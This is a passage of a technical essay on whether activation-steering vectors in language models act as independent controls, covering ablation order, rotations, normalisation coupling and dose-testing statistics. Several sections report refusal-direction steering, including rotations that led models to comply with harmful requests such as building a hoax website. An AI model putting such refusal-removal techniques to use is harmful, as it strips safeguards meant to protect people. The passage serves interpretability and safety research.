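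Any real content has to come from the maps on either side of the activation. On the input side, suppose that g turns a harmless request into a harmful version of the same request. Adding v represents this change only if

f(g·w) = f(w) + v for every prompt w.

A difference of means guarantees this only on average. If making one request harmful shifts its activation by (2, 0) and making another harmful shifts its activation by (0, 2), the mean shift is (1, 1), which is wrong for both. Steering can also produce an activation that no prompt produces, and the equation doesn't cover such activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether successful steering reproduces activations that the model would reach by itself. The later layers determine whether a shift that changes only *a* also changes only one behaviour.

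### Ablating directions

Because an ablation has no inverse, it cannot belong to a group action, but two ablations can still commute or fail to commute. Let u and v have length one, write Pᵤ and Pᵥ for their ablations, and let PᵤPᵥ mean "first v, then u". Multiplying out gives

PᵤPᵥx = x − (u·x)u − (v·x)v + (u·v)(v·x)u

PᵥPᵤx = x − (u·x)u − (v·x)v + (u·v)(u·x)v

and the difference between them is

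(u·v)[(v·x)u − (u·x)v]

This is zero for every x if u and v are orthogonal. If they are not, the ablations commute only if the expression in square brackets is zero for every x. When x is perpendicular to u, the second term vanishes, so v·x must be zero too. That holds for all such x only if v is parallel to u. Two ablations therefore commute only if their directions are orthogonal or parallel, and in the parallel case they are the same operation.

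With u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the two orders give:

- u first: (2, 1) → (0, 1) → (−0.48, 0.36)
- v first: (2, 1) → (0.8, −0.6) → (0, −0.6)

In each case, the second ablation partly restores the direction that the first one removed. After ablating u and then v, the activation has a component of −0.48 along u, although the developer had set that component to zero.

If θ is the angle between the directions, the results of ablating them in the two orders differ by |cos θ| sin θ times the length of the part of x that lies in the plane of u and v. This difference is small for unrelated directions. *Steering the Language Axis* notes that random vectors in its model's 2,048 dimensions are almost orthogonal to the direction it studies. The typical cosine would be about 0.02, so changing the order would change the result by about 2 percent of that length. Directions for related concepts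 can be much less orthogonal. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) compared steering vectors for conversational tones at one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and found cosines of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". For either pair, changing the order would change the result by about 40 percent of that length.

There are two ways to remove this dependence on order. One is to remove the whole plane of u and v at once, which takes (2, 1) to (0, 0) in the example but combines the two controls into one. The other is to subtract au instead of (u·x)u, where a is the coefficient in x = au + bv + w. Subtracting au and bv gives the same result in either order. But subtracting au from (2, 1) leaves (0.75, 1), which still has a dot product of 0.75 with u, so a later layer that measures the concept by that dot product would still detect it.

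The version of ablation in *Steering the Language Axis*, which sets a component to its average value, has the same problem:

x′ = x − (r·(x − μ))r

Here μ is the mean activation. Two such ablations with the same μ are ordinary ablations when activations are measured relative to μ, so they too commute only when their directions are orthogonal or parallel.

Dean and colleagues extended disentanglement to transformations without inverses, and their extension covers orthogonal ablations, each of which sets its own coordinate to zero and leaves the other unchanged. Orthogonality thus matters for ablation in a way that it does not for addition, even when a developer uses the same vector for both. Yao and colleagues make a related point about the refusal experiments by Arditi and colleagues, which added the refusal vector at its full length but used only its direction for ablation. Yao and colleagues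 argue that the two uses involve different mathematical objects, although both count as evidence for a single refusal direction.

### Rotating within a plane

Rotations by every angle within a fixed plane form a linear group action, as they do in the grid world, because each rotation has an inverse and is multiplication by a matrix. If perpendicular unit vectors b₁ and b₂ span the plane, a rotation changes only the activation's coordinates (p, q) along them.

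Except for half turns and full turns, two rotations, each in a single plane, commute only if their planes are identical or completely perpendicular. Each rotation must map the other's plane to itself, and the only planes it maps to themselves are its own and those completely perpendicular to it. Two half turns also commute if their planes share one line and are otherwise perpendicular. Rotations in the same plane change the same coordinates, so only completely perpendicular planes satisfy the splitting condition.

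Each plane has two axes, so there are four dot products between the axes of one plane and those of the other. All four must be zero, so it is not enough for the two main axes to be orthogonal. For example, if one plane contains the first and third coordinate axes and the other contains the second and third, the planes share the third axis. The rotations then behave like turns of a solid object about two different axes, and their order matters.

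Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, introduced a steering method based on such rotations. They calibrated it on 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, recording activations just before the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. The difference between the mean harmful and mean harmless activations at each point gave a candidate refusal direction. They chose the candidate most similar to the others as b₁. For b₂, they took the main axis of variation among the candidates and removed its component along b₁. They used the plane spanned by b₁ and b₂ throughout the model.

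Their method has two versions. One rotates every activation by the same angle φ, which is a group action. The other rotates every activation to the same final angle θ:

(p, q) → √(p² + q²) (cos θ, sin θ)

This second version cannot be undone because it can turn different vectors into the same one. With θ = 90 degrees, (3, 4) and (5, 0) both become (0, 5). Two such operations in the same plane also don't commute if they set different angles. Setting the angle to 20 degrees and then to 200 degrees leaves it at 200, while the reverse order leaves it at 20. Operations in perpendicular planes do commute, and each changes only the coordinates in its own plane.

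Vu and Nguyen's experiments mostly used an adaptive form of the second version, which rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along the refusal direction. They tested target angles around the full circle in 10-degree steps, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As the angle increased, the models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing, though the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B refused at 20 degrees, gave a hesitant answer at 100, complied at 200 and suggested a responsible alternative at 300. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models.

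Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, except for Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. Vu and Nguyen suggest that other features also lie partly in the refusal plane, and that smaller models are more prone to this. If so, the refusal plane is not perpendicular to all the other features the model uses.

Vu and Nguyen also show that addition and ablation become rotations if the activation's length stays fixed. Addition turns the activation towards the steering vector by less than 180 degrees, and ablation turns it until it is at 90 degrees to the vector. Each activation turns in its own plane, which contains both the activation and the vector, so there is no common plane to compare with that of a second intervention. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) reviews several rotation methods, including Spherical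 Steering, which also lacks a common plane because it turns each activation directly towards the refusal vector.

Ghasemi and colleagues found that applying two Angular Steering rotations in sequence can give different results depending on their order. Their method, ORBIT, avoids this by using a single rotation. It combines the planes of all the attributes into one subspace and turns the activation within it towards a weighted sum of the attribute directions. Directions that the activation currently points away from get more weight.

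ORBIT's joint rotation makes the two controls depend on each other, even if the original planes are perpendicular. Suppose that an activation has coordinates (−3, 4) in the plane for attribute A and (−3, 0) in the plane for attribute B, where the first coordinate in each plane measures the attribute. Rotating the activation separately within each plane until it points along that plane's attribute direction gives 5 for A and 3 for B, in either order. The joint rotation gives 4.12 for both, because the two attributes now share a fixed total length. With B switched off, A would be 5, so the setting for B affects A. The shared length therefore creates a trade-off even between orthogonal attributes, which Ghasemi and colleagues describe as the ideal case, in which no trade-offs are needed.

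### How later layers couple separate shifts

Even if two interventions change separate parts of an activation, the model's next step can mix them. Most current models rescale each activation with an operation called RMSNorm before the attention and feed-forward parts use it. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm moves every activation straight towards or away from the origin until it lies on a sphere of fixed radius, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor.

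For example, rescaling (1, 1, 1) onto a sphere of radius one makes each coordinate 0.577. If the developer first adds 2 to the first coordinate, the activation is (3, 1, 1), and rescaling gives (0.905, 0.302, 0.302). The second coordinate has fallen from 0.577 to 0.302, although the shift was orthogonal to it.

Adding 2 to the second coordinate alone would raise it to 0.905 after rescaling, and adding 2 to both would make it 0.688. The interaction on the second coordinate is therefore 0.688 − 0.302 − 0.905 + 0.577, or about 0.06, in addition to a cross-effect of −0.28. Rescaling destroys the splitting, but the shifts still commute, since either order gives (3, 3, 1) before rescaling.

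For small shifts, the derivative of RMSNorm in *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the size of the cross-effect. A shift of ε along u changes the rescaled component along an orthogonal direction v by

−ε√D (u·x)(v·x) / ‖x‖³

where D is the number of dimensions and ‖x‖ is the length of the activation. The effect is zero to this order if the activation has no component along u or none along v. For larger shifts, the total length matters. If u is perpendicular to the activation and the shift is a tenth as long as the activation, every other component shrinks by 0.5 percent. If the shift is as long as the activation, they shrink by 29 percent. This kind of coupling should therefore be negligible for gentle steering and substantial for strong steering.

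Rotations do not change an activation's length, so two rotations in perpendicular planes still change separate parts of the activation after RMSNorm. This does not show that preserving length is always best. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tested seven language models on four sets of concepts. Classifiers given only an activation's direction detected concepts almost as well as those given the whole activation, while classifiers given only its length did little better than chance. The paper nevertheless concludes that length is relevant to steering.

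The feed-forward part can couple interventions even when the length stays the same. For example, a unit might output a + b − 1.5 when this is positive and zero otherwise. If a and b both start at 0, raising only one of them to 1 leaves the output at zero, but raising both to 1 gives 0.5. This is an interaction without any cross-effect, and no property of the two directions at the steered layer would reveal it.

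### A matching action almost always exists

Equivariance, which is meant to connect transformations of activations to changes in the prompts, imposes no real constraint if the action on activations can take any form. As Higgins and colleagues note, a one-to-one f always has the matching action g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). For a language model, this action amounts to a lookup table. Making an activation "more harmful" means finding the prompt that produced it, rewriting that prompt to be more harmful and running the model again. The same construction would give an equivariant action even if the activations were randomly reassigned to different prompts, so equivariance alone doesn't show how the model organises its concepts.

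Yao and colleagues similarly observe that a researcher who claims a representation is linear can always make the claim well defined by allowing fewer changes of coordinates or by claiming less. They therefore judge a claim's strength by the largest group of coordinate changes under which it still holds.

The requirement that the parts be linear subspaces is what first gives the definition some force. Let a and b be two concepts that are each either absent (0) or present (1) in a prompt, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Changing a may move the activation only within the first subspace, and changing b only within the second, so f(a, b) must be a sum p(a) + q(b). It follows that

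f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0

In other words, the four activations must form a parallelogram. The left side has the same form as the interaction between two steering vectors, but it measures activations instead of behaviour. Four randomly reassigned activations would almost never satisfy this equation.

Linear subspaces alone still allow the shift for a concept to vary with the topic. Making a request harmful could move the activation by (2, 0) for questions about chemistry and by (3, 0) for questions about finance. Additive steering makes the stronger assumption that one fixed vector works for all prompts:

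f(1, b, c) − f(0, b, c) = u for every b and every topic c.

Requiring the action to be linear excludes more representations, such as the grid world's whole-number coordinates. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* proves that, under this requirement, representing the two directions of movement alone takes at least four dimensions.

A trained model will satisfy these equations only approximately. Suppose the activations are (0, 0) with neither concept, (2, 0) with the first, (1, 2) with the second and (3.1, 2.2) with both. Under the parallelogram equation, the activation with both would be (3, 2). The difference, (0.1, 0.2), is about a tenth as long as the shift for either concept. The definition sets no limit on how large this difference can be.

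## Testing a pair of interventions in a running model

The three conditions of Higgins and colleagues are exact requirements on activations, but a developer needs conditions on the model's answers that allow some error. Deriving these from the original three requires the further assumption that the truthfulness readout depends only on the part of the activation that the truthfulness vector moves, and the refusal readout only on the part that the refusal vector moves. If this assumption fails, later layers can mix the two parts, as RMSNorm does, so even a perfect split at the steered layer does not guarantee that truthfulness and refusal can be steered independently in the model's answers.

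### Four measurable conditions

Let T(α, β) and R(α, β) be the truthfulness and refusal readouts when the truthfulness vector has strength, or dose, α and the refusal vector has dose β. Under the extra assumption, the definition implies four things:

- Equal effect: T(α, β) − T(0, β) is the same for every β, and R(α, β) − R(α, 0) is the same for every α.
- No cross-effect: R(α, β) = R(0, β) and T(α, β) = T(α, 0) at every pair of doses.
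- Additive doses: on some scale φ, each dose moves the readout by a fixed step, so that φ(T(α, β)) = φ(T(0, β)) + cα, with the same φ and c for every prompt.
- Matching input: the steered activation is the one that a suitably changed prompt would have produced.

If there is no cross-effect at any pair of doses, T does not depend on β, so the effects are equal. Equal effect is still worth testing separately, because it can hold even when there is a constant cross-effect, which a developer can correct. The two-by-two design checks both conditions at only one pair of doses.

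Additive doses follow from the group action, in which a dose of α followed by a dose of α′ equals a single dose of α + α′. If the readout captures everything relevant about its part of the activation, the effect of the next dose depends only on the current readout. A single prompt can't test this, because any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line on some scale. Testing several prompts is demanding because their dose curves must all be the same curve shifted sideways. For example, if successive equal doses raise one prompt's refusal rate from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.88, a second prompt that starts at 0.73 must reach 0.88 after one dose. If it reaches only 0.80, no common scale makes the doses add.

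Log-odds are the natural candidate for φ. In a simplified model, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that a dose α multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M is a fixed number for that token, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The log-odds between two tokens therefore change in proportion to the dose. Bigelow and colleagues tested a similar rule, that examples and steering add in log-odds, on prompts with up to 128 worked examples of the target behaviour, which gave the model many different starting points. Their predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. This is good support for the rule, though curves that run from near 0 to near 1 can correlate highly and still differ in places.

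Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared whole dose curves for the same vectors in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents. In all five qualifying combinations of model and steering task, shifting the chat curve sideways explained the agent curve better than stretching it vertically. The sideways shift alone achieved a median of 95 percent of the possible improvement in fit. But in three of the five, the size of the shift differed between the lower and upper parts of the curve, so the doses added only approximately.

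Additivity fails when a dose-response curve rises and then falls. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the expression of a steered trait rose at low strengths, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell throughout. Two doses on opposite sides of the peak can give the same readout, but adding a further dose raises the readout from the lower one and reduces it from the higher one. No rescaling can make such effects additive, so additivity can hold only below the peak.

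### Does steering reproduce a changed input?

The matching-input condition cannot hold exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that an activation steered with a difference-of-means vector almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered activation has probability zero of landing on one. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers and does not bound the distance between a steered activation and the nearest natural one, so any test must set a tolerance.

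*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests the condition by comparing steering with the model's own activations. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task followed by a new question. Correct prompts gave every example its proper answer, while shuffled prompts attached the same answers to the wrong examples. The steering vector was computed by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over 45 correct prompts.

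All five interventions started from the shuffled prompt and acted only on its last token:

1. Replace the activation with the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and at every later layer.
2. Make that replacement at the chosen layer only.
3. Add the steering vector at its usual strength.
4. Add the steering vector scaled down to the length of the natural difference between the two prompts.
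5. Add other directions, scaled to the length of the full steering vector.

The score is the gain in log-probability of the right answer over a fixed wrong one, as a fraction of the gain from replacing activations at all the remaining layers. Each model answered 64 new prompts, with these results:

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
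| Correct activation, all remaining layers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Correct activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| This prompt's natural difference, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural difference, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |

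The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answer without recreating the activation that the correct prompt would have produced. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well, so even a strong effect on the intended readout did not show that the vector carried the intended concept.

The results cover one task and one layer per model, selected because steering worked well there. Even inserting the correct activation at that one place has almost no effect. The earlier tokens still contain the shuffled examples, and the later layers still attend to them. For tasks like these, a new prompt's effect may be spread over many tokens and layers, in which case no vector added at one point could match it.

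In another experiment in the paper, an edit did act like a changed input. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves through eight states and write down each state as it went. Each state combined a four-valued part, which the model could tally from the moves in any order, with a hidden bit that depended on their order. At a token that recorded the hidden bit, the researchers left the written token unchanged but shifted its activation, within a 16-dimensional subspace, by the average difference in activation between the bit's two values. The model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80 percent of cases for one system of moves and 91 percent for another, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same dimension. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's result changed to match.

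This is close to a direct test of equivariance, because the edit has to work with whatever transformation comes next. A steering vector built for the same task also produced the target state on 64 percent of held-out examples. The answers alone would not have distinguished the two interventions, but the steering vector's cosine with the successful edit was only 0.25, and at most 13 percent of its squared length lay in the edited subspace.

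### Later layers correct perturbations

Adding v and then subtracting it at the same layer restores the activation exactly. Subtracting it at a later layer restores the normal computation only if the layers in between leave v unchanged. If they shrink it to 0.4v, subtracting v leaves a shift of −0.6v.

There is now considerable evidence that layers alter such shifts. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Doubling the earlier layer's contribution made the next layer counteract it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer partly replaced it, especially early in the model.

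The correction is stronger in some directions than in others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer's response to small changes with a matrix and examined the fifty directions of that matrix along which the previous layer contributed most. In many directions, the response was near −1 times the change, which cancels it almost completely. In others, it was near 0.5 times the change, which makes the change about one and a half times as large. Two steering vectors of equal length could therefore reach the output with very different strengths. However, the experiment scaled the model's own contributions rather than using steering vectors.

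*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected concept vectors into Llama 3.1 8B. The component along the injected direction decayed roughly exponentially over the later layers. Yet when the researchers injected a vector into one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model identified that sentence with up to 88 percent accuracy. The later layers must have copied information about the injection into other directions, so a fading shift does not mean the model has returned to its original state.

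In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe the basins that corrected activations move into. They found that natural activations lie in these regions, where the layers draw nearby points together relative to their surroundings. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones at first shrank in layers where natural activations grow, but over further layers their growth approached the natural pattern.

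In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for compliance and another for refusal. They asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens stayed in that basin without further steering because the model was continuing a reply that had already begun as a refusal. This demonstration used only a few examples, but a larger experiment on steering the output language supports the account. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the best fixed dose left 8.2 percent of outputs non-Chinese. Choosing the dose separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, reduced this to 6.6 percent.

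Basins also mean that steering doses no longer add. Suppose a shift of length 1 is enough to leave a basin and the layers erase anything shorter. Then a single shift of 1.2 changes the behaviour, but two shifts of 0.6 at well-separated layers do nothing. Undoing a shift also becomes unreliable. If some layers bring two activations a thousand times closer together, an inverse may exist mathematically, but it would magnify every error a thousandfold. Steering steps spread over several layers therefore behave less like a group than like the transformations without inverses that Dean and colleagues studied.

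The same mechanism can make two vectors interact. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated early activations towards pairs of nearly orthogonal concept directions, such as wealth and gender, and recorded how far they had to push before a late activation changed substantially. If a and b are the two pushes, each as a fraction of the push needed alone, the change occurs roughly when

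aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters. With a very large p, each direction has its own threshold, regardless of the push along the other. Across 318 pairs in Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.3, against about 2.0 for random directions, and results were similar in five other models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim stress the difference from 2, which suggests that the model processes concept directions specially. For steering two concepts at once, it matters more that 2.3 is far below the values that would give separate thresholds. At p = 2.3, two pushes that are each 74 percent of what is needed alone are enough together, so a developer who tested them separately could find no effect from either. However, the experiment measured changes in activations, not in behaviour.

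Undoing a step can still work in practice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also reports adding fourteen steering vectors at their usual layers and subtracting them later. Subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless it came near the end of the network, at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. These vectors may have been too long for the layers to absorb. The result also concerns the model's answers, which can return to the original even when the activation does not. A developer who relies on undoing a step should run the model with the vector added and then subtracted, and compare both readouts with those of an untouched run.

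### Two directions for moral judgement

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested a pair of directions for statistical separation, steering effects and order effects. Each question about a moral scenario appeals either to a rule or to consequences (its "style"), and the correct answer is either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" (its "polarity"). The 1,452 examples came mostly from three existing benchmarks. They included 720 for training, with 180 for each combination of style and polarity, 240 for validation, 240 for testing, 32 hand-written questions with new phrasings and 220 legal items.

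Shi trained one linear classifier for style and another for polarity on the activations of three models, and used the classifiers' weights as directions. Projecting each activation onto a direction gives one number, and the table shows how these numbers correlate with the labels and with each other:

| Model | Layer | Style direction with style | Style direction with polarity | Polarity direction with polarity | Style projection with polarity projection |
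|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

In Qwen, the polarity direction's correlation with style was also only 0.022. Shi calls the two directions orthogonal based on these correlations, but they describe the projected data and do not give the angle between the directions. The balanced design also makes a low correlation between the projections likely, because style and polarity are uncorrelated in the training set and each projection mostly follows its own label. Given the other correlations for Qwen, the last figure in its row could not have exceeded about 0.27, whatever the directions were.

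The style direction may partly detect the wording of the templates. Its classifier was perfect on the benchmark test set, but so were classifiers that only counted words. On the 32 new phrasings, it was right 19 times (59 percent), which is compatible with guessing. A hand-made keyword list reached 75 percent.

Shi then steered Qwen and found that the style and polarity vectors, though statistically separate, did not control its behaviour separately. Shi measured the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable", which the style vector should not have changed if the two controls were separate. At a strength of 60, the style vector raised the log-odds by 2.03 on rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". The polarity vector raised them by only 1.11 on the same questions. The sign-reversed style vector lowered the log-odds by 0.64 on one kind of consequence question and 1.38 on the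 other.

The style vector had a cross-effect, but its sign is unclear. Shi's comparison of layers gives −1.08 instead of +2.03 for the same kind of question at the same layer and strength. Part of the effect may also be general disturbance from adding any vector. At a strength of 40, the style vector moved the log-odds by an average of 1.72 in absolute value, while two random vectors moved them by 0.78 and 0.64.

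A cross-effect might be expected here, because rewriting a question from consequences to rules changed the model's judgement by a similar amount. The style vector may therefore have correctly imitated a change of style. If changing one concept in the prompt naturally changes the other behaviour, a vector that matches the changed prompt must have a cross-effect, so it cannot meet both the no-cross-effect and matching-input conditions.

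Shi's experiment also has no behavioural measure of style. On neutral prompts, the projection onto the style direction had almost no correlation (−0.056) with the reasoning style the model used spontaneously. It is therefore unknown whether the style vector controls reasoning style. Ablating the two directions also had almost no selective effect, which Shi attributes to the model storing the same information in several places.

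### What swapping the layers measures

Shi also tested whether order mattered by applying one vector at layer 5 and the other at layer 10, then swapping them. The average absolute difference between the two results was 0.719 over 30 test examples. For 100 pairs of random vectors, the mean difference was 0.915 (standard deviation 0.134), and the 0.719 fell at the 8th percentile of these. Shi reports t = −4.20 and p < 0.0001, and concludes that the pair commutes significantly better than random pairs.

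The published numbers do not support that p-value. With only 100 random pairs, even a value below all of them would give a p-value of about 0.01. The observed value of 0.719 is 1.46 standard deviations below the random mean of 0.915 (standard deviation 0.134), which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.07 under a normal distribution. The percentile gives about 0.08, meaning that about one random pair in twelve commuted at least as well as the style and polarity vectors, so the result is at most a weak hint.

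A more basic problem is that swapping layers does not measure interference. Suppose that the layers between the two sites simply double every activation. Applying u first and v second, and then the reverse, gives

2(x + u) + v = 2x + 2u + v

2(x + v) + u = 2x + 2v + u

Whichever vector comes first is doubled, so swapping the order changes the doses. The results therefore differ by u − v, even though neither vector changes the other's effect.

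The difference also shrinks as the vectors become more alike. For unit vectors, it is √2 if they are orthogonal, 0.63 if their cosine is 0.8, and zero if they are identical. A small order effect could therefore mean that the two vectors do the same thing, rather than that they are separate controls.

Keeping each vector at its own layer and computing the interaction avoids this problem. In the doubling example it is

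(2x + 2u + v) − (2x + 2u) − (2x + v) + 2x = 0

which correctly shows no interference. A swap is informative only if the developer first adjusts the doses so that each vector has the same separate effect at both layers. Here that means using v/2 at the earlier layer and 2u at the later one, which gives 2x + 2u + v again. In a real model, no single factor may work for every prompt.

### A practical protocol

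The developer should first decide on the readouts, the scale and the largest acceptable side effect, and then divide the prompts into three sets: one for making the vectors, one for choosing layers and doses, and one for the final measurement. If the developer chooses the dose with the smallest measured cross-effect and reports that same measurement, the report will understate the cross-effect. The final set should also contain new phrasings and new sources, since Shi's classifiers were perfect on familiar templates and close to chance on unfamiliar ones.

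The developer next tests the two vectors together over a grid of doses. Pinto requires at least five doses that cover at least a fourfold range and bracket the midpoint of the response. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of steering in an agent was 7 percent of its effect in chat at one dose and 111 percent at another, so a test at a single dose could have suggested that steering was much weaker in the agent or about as strong. Five doses of each vector, including zero, make 25 combinations. If the readout is a yes-or-no answer, the developer can calculate log-odds directly from the model's probabilities, which makes a large grid practical.

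The grid of doses should stop where the output loses coherence. In one of Pinto's cases, with OLMo-2-7B, the response in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and dropped to about zero at 43, after coherence had collapsed. A curve fitted to all the doses implied that the agent needed about 20 units more than the chat model to reach half the full effect. The doses at which the measured responses crossed one half implied that the agent needed about 4 units less than the chat model.

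Steering with random vectors of the same length shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, plots each dose curve against a band from ten random vectors. In its Gemma model, the curves for the real vectors were outside the band by the time steering strength reached 1,000 and were furthest from it at 2,000. The number of random vectors limits how small the p-value can be. If a real vector beats all m random ones, the one-sided p-value is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.17 for five random vectors and 0.09 for ten, and at least nineteen are needed to reach 0.05.

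The developer should also report each type of prompt separately, because opposite effects can cancel in an average. In Shi's comparison of layers, the style vector at layer 10 changed the log-odds by −1.08 on rule questions and +0.92 on consequence questions when the correct answer was "acceptable". These changes average to −0.08, even though the vector affected both groups.

A non-significant result does not show that two vectors are independent. With 60 responses per run and rates near one half, a measured cross-effect of exactly zero has a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±18 points. If non-significance counted as independence, a small experiment would be more likely than a large one to find it. To avoid this, the developer chooses an equivalence margin before the experiment and claims independence only if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. This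 limits the risk of a false claim to 5 percent. If the claim covers a whole grid, every interval must lie within the margin.

The margin should reflect the harm a side effect could cause. A margin of five percentage points may be acceptable for a refusal rate near 50 percent. But if a model answers 1 percent of harmful requests, a five-point rise would multiply the harmful answers by six, so the margin should be much tighter or set in log-odds.

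The number of independent responses needed in each run is

n = k z² p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the underlying rate and d the effect or margin. The factor k is 2 for a cross-effect, which compares two runs, and 4 for an interaction, which combines four. For 80 percent power, z is 2.80 to detect an effect of size d at the usual 5 percent level. To establish equivalence when the true effect is zero, z is 2.93. With p = 0.50 and d = 0.05, this gives approximately:

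| | Detect a 5-point effect | Show that the effect is within ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-effect | 1,570 per run | 1,710 per run |
| Interaction | 3,140 per run | 3,430 per run |

Detecting a 5-point interaction thus takes about 12,600 responses over the four runs. Using the same prompts in every run reduces this number, by half if the responses to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between runs. Sampling many responses to a few prompts helps much less, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

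## Why orthogonal directions are not enough

Developers need about 1,700 responses per run to show that a cross-effect stays within five percentage points, but none to compute the angle between two steering vectors. If orthogonal vectors were always independent controls, developers could skip most of the testing. Some methods already rely on orthogonality. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) orthogonalises its vectors because naively combined personality traits interfere with each other.

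The argument for this shortcut starts from a simple fact. Suppose the model measures refusal by the dot product r·x, and the truthfulness vector v is orthogonal to r. Then

r·(x + αv) = r·x

at every strength α, and ablating v leaves r·x unchanged as well. To conclude that truthfulness and refusal are independent in the model's answers, a developer needs five premises:

1. The model represents both concepts as directions.
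2. The vector that steers a concept is also the direction along which the model measures it.
3. The ordinary dot product is the right test of whether two directions are orthogonal.
4. The later layers keep the two concepts apart.
5. Each behaviour depends only on how strongly the activation expresses its own concept.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, which covers all the features a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. The strong version is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Evidence supports the weak version for many concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, but evidence for one concept, model or layer does not carry over to another.

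Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three meanings of "linear representation". Differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" may be parallel, a linear classifier may be able to detect the concept, or adding a vector may change the concept and nothing else. To connect the three, they analyse the last step of a language model, where one vector λ represents the context and a vector γ(y) represents each word y in the vocabulary:

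P(y | context) ∝ exp(λ·γ(y))

In this framework, a concept is a contrast between words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The English–French and English–Russian contrasts are not causally separable, because they cannot vary independently.

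Truthfulness and refusal do not fit this framework well. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness does not correspond to specific pairs of tokens. The two concepts also may not be causally separable. A reply that only declines to help contains no answer that could be true or false, so a truthful refusal may be no different from an untruthful one.

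*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses "causally separable" differently, for concepts where intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. This makes it true by definition that causally separable concepts can be steered independently, whereas under the original definition that is a substantial claim that needs a proof.

### Steering vectors and readout directions

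Suppose that all the word differences for a concept W point along one direction γ_W. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are then a positive constant times λ·γ_W, so γ_W is the direction along which the model measures the concept. A steering vector λ_W should raise W without affecting any causally separable concept Z. Park and colleagues prove that such a vector satisfies

λ_W·γ_W > 0 and λ_W·γ_Z = 0

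Adding the gender vector at any strength therefore changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but not those of "King" over "king".

The theorem requires the steering vector for one concept to be orthogonal to the readout direction for the other, but the two steering vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. For example, if the readout directions are γ_W = (1, 0) and γ_Z = (0.6, 0.8), the vectors (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 1) steer W and Z without cross-effects, although the cosine between them is −0.6. If a developer instead uses the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first raises the readout for W by 1 but also raises the readout for Z by 0.6.

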